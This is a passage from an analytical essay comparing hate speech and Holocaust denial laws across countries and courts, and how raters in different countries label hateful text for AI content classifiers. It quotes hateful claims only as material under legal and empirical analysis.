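*Vejdeland v. Sweden* (2012) concerned four people who had left about 100 leaflets in lockers at a secondary school. The leaflets called homosexuality deviant and morally destructive and blamed it for the spread of HIV. The judges of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously accepted the Swedish convictions, although the leaflets didn't call for violence. They gave weight to the pupils' impressionable age and their lack of choice in receiving the leaflets.

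The European Court of Human Rights mostly decides what speech states may punish, but it sometimes requires them to act. In *Beizaras and Levickas v. Lithuania* (2020), it found that Lithuania had discriminated against a gay couple when prosecutors refused to investigate violent comments under a photograph of them kissing.

### One leaflet under four tests

Suppose an activist puts a leaflet containing three sentences through every letterbox in a town. The table shows how each sentence would probably fare on its own. The last column shows whether the European Court of Human Rights would let a state punish the activist.

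| Sentence | United States | Canada | Germany | Strasbourg court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Homosexual acts are a sin" | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Probably not |
| "Homosexuality is a disorder" | Lawful | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Uncertain |
| "Homosexuals prey on children and must be barred from teaching" | Lawful | Probably unlawful | Possibly criminal | Probably |

The accusation about children closely resembles claims in the flyers ruled unlawful in *Whatcott*, so a Canadian tribunal could order the activist to stop and pay compensation. A prison sentence would require proof that he meant to promote hatred. In Germany, the outcome would depend on whether judges saw the demand to bar gay teachers as either a call for arbitrary measures or a denial of equal standing. A state defending a conviction in Strasbourg would have a weaker case than Sweden's, because adults can throw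 a leaflet away. Courts also read a leaflet as a whole, so the accusation could make the rest look worse.

The survey answer that homosexuality is "never justifiable" is no harsher than the statement about sin. A developer who excluded only what these four legal systems punish would keep that answer under all four.

### The conviction of Päivi Räsänen

In 2004, Päivi Räsänen, a Finnish doctor and member of parliament, wrote a pamphlet on homosexuality and Christian teaching, which a Lutheran foundation later put online. In March 2026, Finland's Supreme Court convicted her of agitation against a population group, overturning acquittals by two lower courts. It held that her descriptions of homosexuality as sexual deviation and an aberration of psychosexual development were derogatory to homosexuals as a group. It did not find certain other passages in the charge derogatory.

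The conviction covered the period from November 2019 to January 2022, when the text was online, not the original printing. Räsänen and the foundation's manager each received 20 unit fines, which came to 1,800 euros for Räsänen, according to Christianity Daily's *Finnish Lawmaker Convicted of Hate Speech*. The foundation had to pay 5,000 euros, and the defendants had to take down the unlawful passages.

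The court acquitted Räsänen over a 2019 social media post attacking the national church for sponsoring Helsinki Pride. She had used the words "shame" and "sin" and attached a Bible passage that condemned same-sex acts. The judges read the words together with the passage and held that the post wasn't derogatory in the sense that the offence requires.

Law and Pluralism's *Finnish Supreme Court, 2026:27, 26 March 2026*, a summary from an Italian university, explains why the court judged the pamphlet more harshly. The pamphlet's claim that homosexuality is a disorder was false by the standards of modern medicine, and it was a medical and social argument, not a religious doctrine. As a doctor and politician, Räsänen was also more likely to influence the public. So in Finland, a politician may be free to call homosexuality a sin but still commit a crime by calling it a disorder.

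The judges voted three to two to convict over the pamphlet, according to ADF International (2026), a Christian legal organisation that supports Räsänen's defence. They acknowledged that the text did not incite violence and that the offence was not particularly serious. The conviction would therefore be hard to justify under the Rabat test, which requires a probability of action against the group. Finland could instead rely on article 19, since the UN's guidance allows states to restrict some hate speech that falls short of incitement. When the judgment came out, Räsänen was considering an appeal to Strasbourg.

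### Laws against the opposite opinion

In 2013 Russia banned "propaganda of non-traditional sexual relations" aimed at minors, and in 2022 it extended the ban to all ages. A Russian who publicly argues that same-sex relationships are as good as any other can be fined. An AI provider could also breach the law if its model outputs the claim that homosexuality is "always justifiable" to Russian users.

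In *Bayev and Others v. Russia* (2017), the Strasbourg court ruled by six votes to one that the ban violated free expression and discriminated against gay people. Russian courts had fined the three activists who brought the case for displaying banners, one of which called homosexuality normal. Russia argued that the law protected morals, health and children. The judges saw no evidence that hearing about homosexuality harmed children, and refused to make a minority's rights depend on the majority's approval. The law probably had majority support, since fewer than half of the Russians in Skaaning and Krishnarajan's survey would allow such speech. The European Convention stopped binding Russia in September 2022.

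Other countries have passed similar laws. Hungary restricted under-18s' access to portrayals of homosexuality in 2021, and Georgia banned the promotion of same-sex relationships in schools and broadcasting in 2024. Uganda's 2023 law punishes the "promotion of homosexuality" with up to 20 years in prison. These governments say they are protecting children or families, so a developer can't tell from a law's stated aim whether it protects a vulnerable group or silences one.

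Blasphemy laws protect beliefs as well as believers. Criticising a doctrine, for example by saying that the Quran is false, differs from attacking people, for example by saying that Muslims should be driven out of a town. The Rabat Plan in OHCHR's report calls on states to repeal blasphemy laws. Many of these laws protect some religions more than others, and governments have used them to persecute religious minorities, dissenters and atheists. The plan also states that freedom of religion doesn't include a right to a religion that is free from criticism or ridicule.

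European judges have not fully followed this advice. In *E.S. v. Austria* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a fine for a woman who had suggested in a seminar that Muhammad had paedophilic tendencies, reasoning that the Austrian courts had protected religious peace.

### How common hate speech laws are

*HATEPRISM* (Rizwan, Yimam and colleagues, 2025) compares 14 countries, including Germany, India, Brazil, South Africa, China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates, and reports that all but the United States regulate hate speech. Six of the 14 have rules specifically on online hate speech, four use community service as a punishment, and three encourage alternatives to removal, such as replying to hateful posts or suggesting less abusive wording.

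The comparison shows that hate speech laws are common, but it doesn't show that countries agree on what to ban. Because it only asks whether a country has such a law, it groups Germany with Russia, which bans speech in favour of gay people. Rizwan and colleagues chose the countries partly because the team knew them well, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. They also found that only 16 per cent of the 38 research datasets they examined had been checked against national hate speech laws. A filter trained on unchecked data may not follow the law of the country where a developer uses it.

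Australia tightened its hate laws in January 2026, after a mass shooting at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Parliament gave the government new powers to ban hate groups and to refuse or cancel visas. The government had also proposed making it a crime to promote racial hatred, but dropped the proposal because it lacked support in the Senate.

### The argument over bans

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends hate speech bans on the grounds of dignity. Members of a minority need to be able to go to work, school or the shops confident that others accept them as equals, and hateful leaflets and posters destroy that confidence even if no violence follows. A critic can reply that a ban hides hostility without removing it, so the confidence may be misplaced. Waldron's supporters can answer that a gay teenager still benefits from walking to school without passing posters that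 call him a danger to children.

The other main argument for hate speech laws is that they protect people from incitement. The majority in *Beauharnais* pointed out that a prominent lawyer had made an inflammatory speech to unemployed workers before a riot in East St. Louis in May 1917. Illinois passed its law the following month. But a far bloodier riot broke out in the same city four days after the law took effect, and another followed in Chicago in 1919. The law evidently didn't prevent mass violence, though nobody can know whether there would have been more without it.

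Researchers still face this difficulty because countries that ban hate speech differ from those that don't in many other ways. The experts at Rabat also found that most government policies against incitement lacked proper assessments of their impact. Most of the rise in American approval of interracial marriage came after *Brandenburg* narrowed the state's power to punish racist speech, so prejudice can fall a long way without bans. The polls don't show whether it would have fallen faster with bans, or how much Black Americans suffered from lawful abuse in the meantime.

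Prosecuting an opinion can also give it a larger audience. The University of Turku's *Beyond Räsänen* describes the Finnish case as a focus for conservative legal campaigning across borders. Few people outside Finland would otherwise have heard of a church pamphlet from 2004. A supporter of bans might answer that courts should judge a law by what it deters as well as by its famous cases, but deterred speech is hard to count.

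There is better evidence for the risk that governments will abuse these laws. The experts at Rabat described an apparently pervasive pattern in which serious incitement often goes unpunished while states use vague incitement laws to persecute minorities. Supporters of bans reply that the remedy is a narrow law. In a report quoted by the Carter Center, an American human rights organisation, a UN special rapporteur urges states to define prohibited speech strictly and reserve criminal law for the gravest cases. This would help in countries with independent courts, but it offers less protection where judges follow the government, because officials there can misuse narrow laws too.

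A company needs less justification to remove an answer from its model than a state needs to punish speech, because the company doesn't fine or imprison anyone. Berezin and colleagues note that a statement can be legally protected and still break a platform's rules without any inconsistency. But a vague exclusion rule can keep a minority's views out of a model's answers, much as a vague law can keep them out of public debate, and the people affected usually can't appeal to a court.

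## Bans on Holocaust denial

Most hate speech laws punish contempt for a group or calls to harm it, but laws against Holocaust denial punish a claim about the past. Deniers of the Holocaust, Nazi Germany's murder of about six million Jews, typically claim that Auschwitz had no gas chambers. That claim contains no slur and names no protected characteristic, so a filter that looks for attacks on groups could easily miss it.

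Falsehood alone rarely makes a statement a crime; anyone may say that the Earth is flat. Supporters of bans on Holocaust denial want it outlawed because they see it as an accusation against living Jews and an attempt to make Nazism respectable again. Denial implies that thousands of survivors lied, and deniers commonly say that Jews invented the story for money or political gain.

Two rulings by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court in 1994 show how hard it is to base a ban on falsehood. As Pech recounts in *The Law of Holocaust Denial in Europe* (2009), the court protected the claim that Germany was not to blame for the outbreak of the Second World War, because it considered this an opinion. Three months later it refused to protect the claim that the Nazis did not persecute Jews, because it considered this a false statement of fact. Pech finds the distinction subjective. The court also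 reasoned that denial insults Jews living in Germany, to whom other Germans have a special responsibility. This second reason explains the different outcomes better, since both claims misstate history but only denial attacks the victims.

A developer who matches a population's opinions could exclude Holocaust denial simply because it is false, however many respondents believe it. But excluding all false beliefs would also remove many that nobody calls hateful, and it would not settle disputes that mix fact with judgement, such as whether a particular massacre was a genocide.

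### The parts of the offence

Denial laws differ in the events they cover, the acts they punish, what else a prosecutor must prove, and the penalty. The table compares nine countries. The entries for the five EU members show each country's main provision on Nazi crimes and come from *Criminalizing Holocaust Denial in the EU* (Rhein-Fischer, Mensing and colleagues, 2025), a compendium of the law in all 27 member states as of March 2025.

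| Country | Events | Acts | Further condition | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Nazi genocide and other Nazi crimes against humanity | Denying, minimising, approving, justifying | None, if public | 6 months to 5 years; up to 10 if the statement reaches many people, 20 if the offender or offence is especially dangerous |
| Germany | Genocide under Nazi rule | Approving, denying, downplaying | Suited to disturbing the public peace | Up to 5 years, or a fine |
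| France | Nazi crimes against humanity | Contesting | None, if public | Up to 1 year |
| Spain | Genocide, crimes against humanity and some war crimes | Denying, seriously trivialising, extolling | Promotes a climate of violence, hostility, hatred or discrimination | 1 to 4 years |
| Hungary | Genocide and other crimes against humanity by Nazi or communist regimes | Denying, doubting, trivialising, justifying | None, if public | Up to 3 years |
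| Canada | The Holocaust | Condoning, denying, downplaying | Wilfully promotes antisemitism | Up to 2 years |
| Israel | Nazi crimes against the Jewish people or humanity | Denying or minimising | Intent to defend the perpetrators or express sympathy with them | Up to 5 years |
| United Kingdom | No specific ban | – | General laws on racial hatred or grossly offensive messages may apply | – |
| United States | No ban | – | – | – |

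The choice of events can leave odd gaps. France's original ban covers Nazi crimes against humanity but not war crimes, so a Paris court could not convict a man who had cast doubt on the Nazi massacre of French civilians at Oradour-sur-Glane in 1944. Poland's law covers only crimes against people who were Polish citizens at the time.

Minimisation is harder to recognise than outright denial. France's highest criminal court allows historians to dispute the number of deaths at a particular camp, but held in 1997 that grossly underestimating it in bad faith is an offence. The defendant had claimed that 125,000 people died at Auschwitz, while historians usually estimate about 1.1 million.

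German judges have disagreed over how to treat protesters who compared Covid-19 rules to Nazi persecution, some of whom wore a yellow star with the word "unvaccinated" in place of "Jew". Rhein-Fischer and colleagues report that a court in Brandenburg linked the original star to preparations for the Holocaust, while one in Braunschweig held that forcing Jews to wear it was not itself an act of genocide. A Frankfurt court found the comparison tasteless but not aimed at making the Holocaust seem less serious. In February 2025, Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the conviction of a man who had posted a picture of a concentration camp gate with the words "Vaccination brings freedom". A filter for "trivialisation" would have to make the same distinctions that divide these judges.

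Some laws punish denial only if a further condition is met, but this may restrict the law less than its wording suggests. In Germany, the denial must be likely to disturb the public peace, but Pech concludes from the case law that judges presume any denial is. Canada and Israel require proof of the speaker's purpose, which is harder to establish.

### How the bans spread

Austria outlawed the Nazi party in 1945 and in 1947 added an offence of reviving Nazi activity, which courts later applied to Holocaust denial. The minimum sentence was five years, and juries were reluctant to impose that for speech. They acquitted the denier Gerd Honsik three times between 1979 and 1989. In 1992 parliament created an explicit denial offence and, to produce more convictions, cut the minimum to one year, which took these cases away from juries.

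Israel banned Holocaust denial in 1986. France followed in 1990 with the Gayssot Act, shortly after vandals desecrated a Jewish cemetery in Carpentras and while the far-right National Front was gaining support. The French Senate rejected the bill three times because it set up an official historical truth. Germany had prosecuted deniers for decades under laws on insult and incitement, but adopted an explicit ban only in 1994, after the acquittal of a well-known neo-Nazi caused an outcry.

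According to Pech, ten of the 27 countries he compares had explicit bans in 2001. The European Union then spent seven years negotiating a common rule, the 2008 Framework Decision on racism and xenophobia. It requires member states to punish people who publicly condone, deny or grossly trivialise Nazi crimes, or other genocides, crimes against humanity and war crimes, in a way likely to incite violence or hatred against a group (Bąkowski, 2022, *Holocaust denial in criminal law*).

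The decision also contains opt-outs. A state may choose to punish only statements that are likely to disturb public order or that are threatening, abusive or insulting. It may also limit the offence of denial to crimes that a court has established in a final judgment. These options allowed countries with strong traditions of free speech to accept the decision, but preserved many of the differences it was meant to reduce.

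Eastern European governments wanted the decision to cover Soviet crimes too. *The Diversity of Legal Governance of Memory in Europe* (Nekoliak, Rhein-Fischer and colleagues, 2025) explains that most communist crimes fall outside it because the denial has to target a group defined by race, colour, religion, descent or origin. Communist regimes mainly persecuted political opponents and the wealthy. Latvia, Lithuania and Hungary have since banned denial of both Nazi and communist crimes. Hungary's first version, from 2010, named the Holocaust, but Viktor Orbán's government removed the reference when it added communism.

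In *R. v. Zundel* (1992), Canada's Supreme Court struck down a law against spreading false news that prosecutors had used against a publisher of Holocaust denial literature, ruling that even deliberate falsehoods are protected expression. The ban that parliament passed in 2022 therefore covers denial only when it wilfully promotes antisemitism, not merely because it is false, and exempts private conversation.

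Sweden adopted a denial law in 2024 after the European Commission had opened proceedings against it for not fully applying the Framework Decision. The law covers denial of crimes that a court has established, if the statement is likely to incite violence or express contempt for a group. Austria's revised law came into force the same year. According to the justice minister, a statement now counts as public if it reaches about ten people, down from about 30. Prosecutors no longer have to show that a minimisation was "gross". But the reform reduced the basic penalty, so some offenders can do community service instead of standing trial.

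### Why the counts differ

Encyclopedias often list about 18 European countries that ban Holocaust denial. Rhein-Fischer and colleagues find a ban in some form in all 27 EU states, and their count leaves out non-EU countries such as Switzerland. The numbers differ partly because some lists predate recent laws, but mostly because sources differ on what counts as a ban.

The compendium's summary table lists 13 EU states that punish denial of at least some Nazi crimes without requiring incitement to hatred. Another nine have an explicit denial offence but generally require incitement, insult or a threat. Italy treats denial as a circumstance that makes another hate crime more serious. Denmark, Estonia, Finland and Ireland have only general hate crime laws that a prosecutor might apply to denial. The number of EU states that ban Holocaust denial could therefore be 13, 22, 23 or 27, depending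 on which of these laws count as bans.

The highest total is a poor guide to what happens in practice. Rhein-Fischer and colleagues know of no conviction for Holocaust denial under Finland's hate speech law, and the European Commission was still pursuing Finland for failing to ban it.

### Where courts have drawn limits

The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, considered the Gayssot Act in *Faurisson v. France* (1996). Robert Faurisson, a literature professor, had told a magazine that the Nazis had no gas chambers for killing people. The committee found that France could punish him, because his statements were likely to strengthen antisemitism and Jews had a right to live without fear of it. But it ruled only on his conviction and warned that the act could lead to violations in other cases. In guidance from 2011,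 the committee said that the covenant does not permit general bans on mistaken opinions about history.

The European Court of Human Rights has been less demanding. In *Garaudy v. France* (2003), it refused to examine a free speech complaint from the philosopher Roger Garaudy, whom French courts had convicted for a book denying the Holocaust. The European court relied on Article 17 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which stops people from using the convention's rights to destroy the rights of others. Bąkowski writes that the court presumes Holocaust denial incites hatred or intolerance, so a government need not prove it each time. Pech objects that judges who apply Article 17 in this way skip the usual question of whether the punishment was necessary.

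In *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights treated denial of the Armenian genocide differently from Holocaust denial. Doğu Perinçek, a Turkish politician, had called the Armenian genocide an "international lie" at public events in Switzerland. He accepted that the Ottoman Empire had deported and massacred Armenians during the First World War, but denied that this was genocide. The court ruled by ten votes to seven that his conviction violated his right to free expression. The majority found that his words did not call for hatred and that Switzerland had no direct link to the events of 1915. They said Holocaust denial, by contrast, always implies antisemitism in countries that experienced Nazi crimes.

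In *Pastörs v. Germany* (2019), the denial was less explicit and the speaker had a stronger claim to protection. Udo Pastörs, a far-right member of a regional parliament, had said in a speech there that others were using "the so-called Holocaust" for political and commercial ends. He did not plainly say that the Holocaust had not happened, but conveyed it through insinuation and the setting. Although judges normally give speech in parliament strong protection, the European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint because he had knowingly told untruths to defame Jews.

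Spain's Constitutional Court reached the opposite conclusion about simple denial in 2007. A court in Barcelona had sentenced Pedro Varela, who sold denial literature in his bookshop, to two years in prison for genocide denial and three for incitement. Eight of the Constitutional Court's 12 judges held that the state could not punish someone merely for transmitting an idea, however repellent. They reasoned that an abstract danger did not justify punishment, and that Spain, unlike Germany, is not a "militant democracy", one that may restrict the rights of people who want to abolish it. In 2015 parliament made denial a crime again, but only if it promotes a climate of violence, hostility, hatred or discrimination.

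These rulings differ mainly on who has to prove the harm. In France and Germany, judges presume that Holocaust denial is harmful, while Spain now requires evidence in each case. The Spanish approach fits the UN committee's guidance better, but it makes prosecution harder when deniers present their claims as scholarship.

### Whether the Holocaust should be a special case

Supporters of banning only Holocaust denial point to the exceptional weight of evidence for the Holocaust, including documents, eyewitnesses, criminal trials and decades of research. That evidence makes denial less excusable, but it can't justify a ban for this genocide alone. International courts have also established the genocides in Rwanda and at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 men and boys in 1995.

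A better argument is that people have long used Holocaust denial to spread hatred of Jews, who still face violence in many countries, and still do. Pech accepts a version of this argument but is too sweeping when he says that only Holocaust deniers are clearly driven by racial hatred. In Bosnia, survivors of Srebrenica live near people who deny or celebrate the killings, and the international official overseeing the peace agreement imposed a ban on genocide denial in 2021. Swiss judges also found a racist motive in Perinçek's case, though the European Court of Human Rights disagreed.

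National responsibility is a good reason for Germany and Austria to treat Nazi crimes separately. It also has some force in France, whose wartime government helped to deport Jews. Countries with no such responsibility have to justify their laws by the harm that denial does to Jews living there now.

France extended its ban to other genocides in 2017, but only to those for which a French or international court has convicted someone. This gives speakers a clear rule, but it leaves out the Armenian genocide, although about 600,000 people of Armenian descent live in France, and in practice it also leaves out colonial slavery. A conviction is a poor indicator of whether denial hurts the victims' descendants, so the rule is hard to defend as a measure of harm.

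A separate ban on Holocaust denial is justified where denial works as an attack on Jews, and the same reasoning supports protecting other groups in similar circumstances. Applying the same rule in every country is harder to justify because the danger varies. Denial of the genocide of the Tutsi, which Rwanda bans, is a much more immediate danger there than in Portugal.

### Memory laws that protect the state

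Bans on Holocaust denial are one kind of memory law, a law that protects or prescribes an account of historical events. Some memory laws protect a nation's reputation instead of the victims of its crimes. In 2005, France told schools to teach the positive role of its colonial rule, then repealed the provision after protests. The same year, Turkish prosecutors charged the novelist Orhan Pamuk with insulting the nation after he said that a million Armenians were killed in Turkey. A court later dropped the case.

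Russia banned the "rehabilitation of Nazism" in 2014, including knowingly spreading false information about Soviet conduct in the Second World War. In 2016 a court fined Vladimir Luzgin, a mechanic from Perm, for sharing an article that said the Soviet Union and Germany had jointly attacked Poland in 1939. Both countries did invade Poland that September, after secretly agreeing to divide it. Nekoliak and colleagues describe Russia's memory laws as repressive and argue that dialogue between historians and countries promotes mutual understanding better than legislation does.

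If a developer removed whatever each country's memory laws forbid, a model for Germany would exclude a falsehood about the murder of Jews, but a model for Russia could exclude a true statement about the invasion of Poland.

### The dispute over bans and their effects

When Austrian legislators explicitly banned Holocaust denial in 1992, they argued that denial damages a society in which survivors and victims' relatives still live. A ban also spares survivors having to prove in court what happened to them. Before the Austrian ban took effect, a Viennese court had appointed an expert who took five years to confirm that the Nazis had murdered Jews with the poison gas Zyklon B. In 1994 Austria's Supreme Court ruled that the existence of the gas chambers needed no further proof.

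Deborah Lipstadt, an American historian of Holocaust denial, opposes these laws. She argues that they turn deniers into martyrs for free speech, let politicians decide what is true about history, and suggest that the evidence isn't strong enough to refute deniers in open debate. The British writer David Irving sued her for libel because she had called him a denier. He lost in London in 2000, after historians had shown in detail how he distorted his sources. In 2006 Austria imprisoned him for speeches he had given there in 1989, and Lipstadt objected.

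Her victory supports the claim that evidence can defeat denial without a ban, but it took years of expert work and more money than most people accused by a denier could afford. Courts can also help deniers by accident. In a 1983 civil case, French judges ruled against Faurisson but declined to find his research careless, and he later presented their words as recognition of his work.

Some critics of the French laws had lost family members in the Holocaust and took the harm of denial seriously. Simone Veil, a politician who had survived Auschwitz, was uneasy that the Gayssot Act turned historical truth into state truth. The historian Pierre Vidal-Naquet, whose parents the Nazis murdered at Auschwitz, campaigned against denial for years but also joined other historians in protesting against memory laws in 2005.

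There is little evidence on the effects of denial bans. The bans don't stop committed deniers. Varela received further convictions in 2008 and 2012 and stood trial again in 2024. Jean-Marie Le Pen, the founder of the National Front, called the gas chambers a "detail" of history in 1987 and lost a civil case over it. He repeated the remark in 2015 and received a criminal conviction. These cases don't show whether fear of prosecution has kept less committed people quiet.

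Bans may also change what deniers say. In Germany, according to Rhein-Fischer and colleagues, outright denial was already marginal before the explicit ban of 1994, and vaguer forms of minimisation were replacing it. The ban therefore can't have caused that change, though earlier prosecutions for insult and incitement may have contributed. In Austria, denial is still typical of right-wing extremists, while members of a newer far-right movement more often play down the Holocaust than deny it.

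Antisemitic incidents rose sharply in late 2023 in Austria, which had banned Holocaust denial for three decades, and in Sweden, which did not yet have a specific ban. An Austrian minister reported a 300 per cent increase in the two weeks after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October. Swedish authorities recorded more than 100 antisemitic hate crimes between the attack and the end of the year, almost five times as many as in the same period of 2022. A denial ban evidently doesn't prevent such a surge, but incidents that follow an attack in the Middle East are a poor measure of the ban's effect. The two countries' figures also aren't directly comparable, because they count different things over different periods.

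## How people in different countries label the same text

A developer who filters a chatbot's answers for hateful content must judge each answer almost instantly, so she will usually rely on a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. The classifier imitates the people who labelled its training examples. Because people in different countries often label the same text differently, which answers she excludes depends partly on who did the labelling.

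### From a rater's judgement to a filter

To build a hate speech classifier, researchers collect texts, mostly social media posts, and pay several people, known as raters, to mark each one as hateful or not. The label with the most votes becomes the text's official label. Engineers train the classifier to predict official labels, and it scores each new text by how likely it is to be hateful. The developer chooses a cut-off score and can delete texts above it from a language model's training data, penalise the model for producing them, or block them before they reach a user.

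Under a majority vote, a post that three of five raters call hateful gets the same label as one that all five call hateful, and the label doesn't show where the raters who disagreed came from.

Researchers often don't report where the raters of hate speech datasets came from. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined 75 such datasets in eight languages, 29 of them in English. None of the English datasets documented the origin of both the texts and the raters. Among the English tweets that could be traced to a country, the United States and Britain were over-represented relative to their shares of the world's English speakers, while India, Nigeria and Pakistan were under-represented. The raters may come from different countries than the tweets. In one set of English tweets from 2018, 48 per cent of the raters were from Venezuela.

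### Five countries and 1,580 posts

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, built a dataset called CREHate to find out how much a rater's country affects the labels when the language stays the same. Of its 1,580 English posts, 980 came from an existing, mostly North American collection, and 150 each came from Australian, British, Singaporean and South African pages on Reddit and YouTube. Five raters from each of those four countries and five from the United States labelled every post, and the majority vote among a country's raters became that country's label.

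The raters received a definition of hate speech and an unusual instruction to consider how people of their own nationality would judge the post. The labels therefore record what raters believe their compatriots think, which may differ from the raters' own views.

All five countries gave the same label to 56.2 per cent of the posts. On another 25.5 per cent, one country differed from the other four. Pairs of countries agreed on an average of 78.8 per cent of posts, ranging from 74.0 per cent for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7 per cent for Australia and Britain.

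One post, an Australian comment about special treatment for Aboriginal people, uses a slur for them. The Australian, British and South African panels labelled it hateful, but the American and Singaporean panels did not. Another is a riddle about trees in Harlem, a New York neighbourhood long associated with Black Americans. The answer implies the racist comparison of Black people with monkeys. Every panel except South Africa's labelled it hateful. Since 77 per cent of the South African raters were Black, they are more likely to have missed the reference to Harlem than to have found the insult acceptable.

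Any two small groups will disagree about some posts, wherever their members come from. To allow for this, Lee and colleagues drew two random groups of five from the 25 labels on each post, ignoring nationality, and compared the groups' majority votes, repeating the process 100,000 times. The random groups agreed on 81 per cent of posts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Chance can't explain the pattern across countries. Average agreement between pairs of countries was about 2.6 standard deviations below the random average, and agreement between Singapore and South Africa was more than eight below it, while Australia and Britain agreed more often than the random groups did.

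Nationality had a small average effect on the labels in CREHate. Randomly formed groups of raters disagreed on 19 per cent of posts and national panels on 21 per cent, a difference of about two percentage points. For Singapore and South Africa, the difference was seven points. Much of the disagreement was between individuals, and five other Australians might have changed many of Australia's labels. A better test would compare two panels from the same country, but CREHate has only one panel per country for each post.

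Lee and colleagues also compared agreement with an index of cultural distance, which measures how far apart two countries' norms are. Countries that were further apart tended to agree less (a correlation of -0.658). But there were only ten pairs of countries, and the correlation mostly reflects how Singapore differs from the rest. Its distance from each of the other four countries is above 2, while every other distance is below 0.5. Of those four, Singapore agreed least with South Africa, even though South Africa is culturally the closest to it.

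Some of the apparent differences between countries may be due to who signs up for paid online work or to the raters' ages. The researchers recruited Singaporeans through one website, Americans through another and everyone else through a third. Of the South African raters, 73 per cent were in their twenties, compared with 3 per cent of the Americans.

### Unknown words, misread jokes and different values

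Raters can disagree because some don't know a word, because they read a joke differently, or because they have different values. Only disagreements that come from different values are about which opinions should be excluded.

A rater who doesn't know a local slur can't recognise the insult. Explaining it would probably change her label, so a developer can reduce this kind of disagreement by hiring local raters or supplying a glossary. The glossary would need regular updates because slurs change. For *Think Outside the Data* (2025), Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha interviewed 22 specialists in detecting harmful content in languages such as Swahili and Tamil. One recalled that people spread hatred around Kenya's 2007 election with the Swahili word for "spots", but in 2022 used a phrase from a popular song.

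A word can also mean different things in different places. Tonneau and colleagues note that "Paki" is a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan and a racial slur in Britain. A Pakistani rater and a British rater could therefore label the same sentence differently even if they agree about racism.

Sarcasm causes a similar problem. In one CREHate post, someone asks whether gay people have cards and whether the cards are sparkly. One reader may take this as friendly teasing and another as contempt. The rest of the conversation might show which was meant.

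More information won't settle a disagreement about values. In one post, the writer tells an Irish person that he supports terrorists because he backs the Provisional IRA, an armed group that killed civilians. Two raters can understand every word and still disagree about whether the post attacks the Irish or condemns a political choice. The developer then has to decide whose judgement to follow.

Lee and colleagues examined 400 of the 692 posts on which countries differed to estimate how common each reason for disagreement was. They attributed 44.3 per cent of the disagreement to ambiguity, most often sarcasm, and 37.5 per cent to subjectivity, which covers opinions on divisive topics and sensitivity to swearing and threats. They attributed the rest to missing information or careless labelling.

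These shares are rough because the researchers inferred the reasons from the posts instead of asking the raters. They assigned "personal bias" to posts on divisive topics, whether or not bias had affected the labels. To isolate disputes about values, someone would have to explain the slurs and jokes to the raters and then ask them to label the posts again.

### Offensiveness in 21 countries

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) covered more of the world than CREHate but measured offensiveness rather than hate speech. Its 4,309 raters came from 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Each rater scored 40 of the 4,554 English social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", and at least three people from every region scored each comment. A comment can be offensive without being hate speech, so the results can't be compared directly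 with CREHate's.

The regions disagreed most about comments that mention a religion, a sexual orientation or transgender people, which are also the topics where a developer is most likely to want exclusions. One commenter asked whether growing American support for adultery, abortion, same-sex marriage and even theft changes God's law. Majorities in the Arab, Indian, Latin American and North American groups found the comment offensive, while majorities in Western Europe, Oceania, sub-Saharan Africa and the region around China did not.

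That split doesn't follow the usual division between liberal and conservative countries, perhaps because people took offence for opposite reasons. An American might object to comparing same-sex marriage with theft, and an Egyptian to suggesting that a majority could overrule God. Both would label the text "offensive", and a classifier trained on those labels could not distinguish their objections.

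Raters could also answer that they did not understand a comment. Those in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so for about 6 per cent of comments, and those elsewhere for 2 to 4 per cent. Americans may have been more willing to admit confusion, since it seems unlikely that they understood English comments less well than Brazilians or Egyptians did. If so, some raters elsewhere labelled comments they had not fully understood.

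After the labelling, Davani and colleagues gave the raters a questionnaire on six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), authority, loyalty and purity. They then sorted the raters into six groups, putting those with similar answers together. The group that endorsed all the values most strongly came mainly from the Indian, Arab and sub-Saharan African regions, while the group that endorsed them least came mainly from Western Europe, Oceania and the region around China.

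The researchers then divided how much a group's members agreed with each other by how much they agreed with outsiders. A ratio above 1 means the members agreed more with each other. The highest ratio for a region was 1.36, in sub-Saharan Africa. Among groups defined by moral values, one had a ratio of 1.46 but another had only 0.75, so shared moral values predicted shared labels less consistently than region did.

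Neither predicted an individual's label well. Agreement within regions was between 0.09 and 0.14, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Davani and colleagues deliberately included many comments that earlier raters disagreed about, which lowers these figures. All the raters also reported reading and writing English well, so those in Egypt or Brazil are a select group. A developer can't treat such labels as the view of a whole population, and the researchers say their results should not be used to define platform policies.

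### How a pooled vote erases one country's judgement

Suppose a company asks 90 Americans and 10 Australians to label a post containing a slur for Aboriginal people. Nine of the Australians recognise the slur and call the post hateful, but only 18 of the Americans do. That makes 27 votes out of 100, so the post's official label is "not hateful". A classifier trained on labels like this will tend to let the slur through, including in Australia.

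If a is the Australian share of the pool, the share of raters who call the post hateful is

0.9a + 0.2(1 − a)

This exceeds one half only when Australians make up more than about 43% of the pool, so adding a few of them for diversity would not change the label.

Combining labels this way can also exclude harmless speech. If most of the labellers are British, "Paki" will count as a slur, and the filter may block a Pakistani who uses the word to describe himself.

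CREHate labels text separately for each country, so annotators in one country can't outvote those in another. But a majority within a country can still outvote a slur's targets, such as Aboriginal people, who are a small minority of Australians. Members of a targeted group may also disagree with each other, and *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) finds that automated moderation misses such differences over slurs that some members of a community have reclaimed.

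### Whether models reproduce a country's labels

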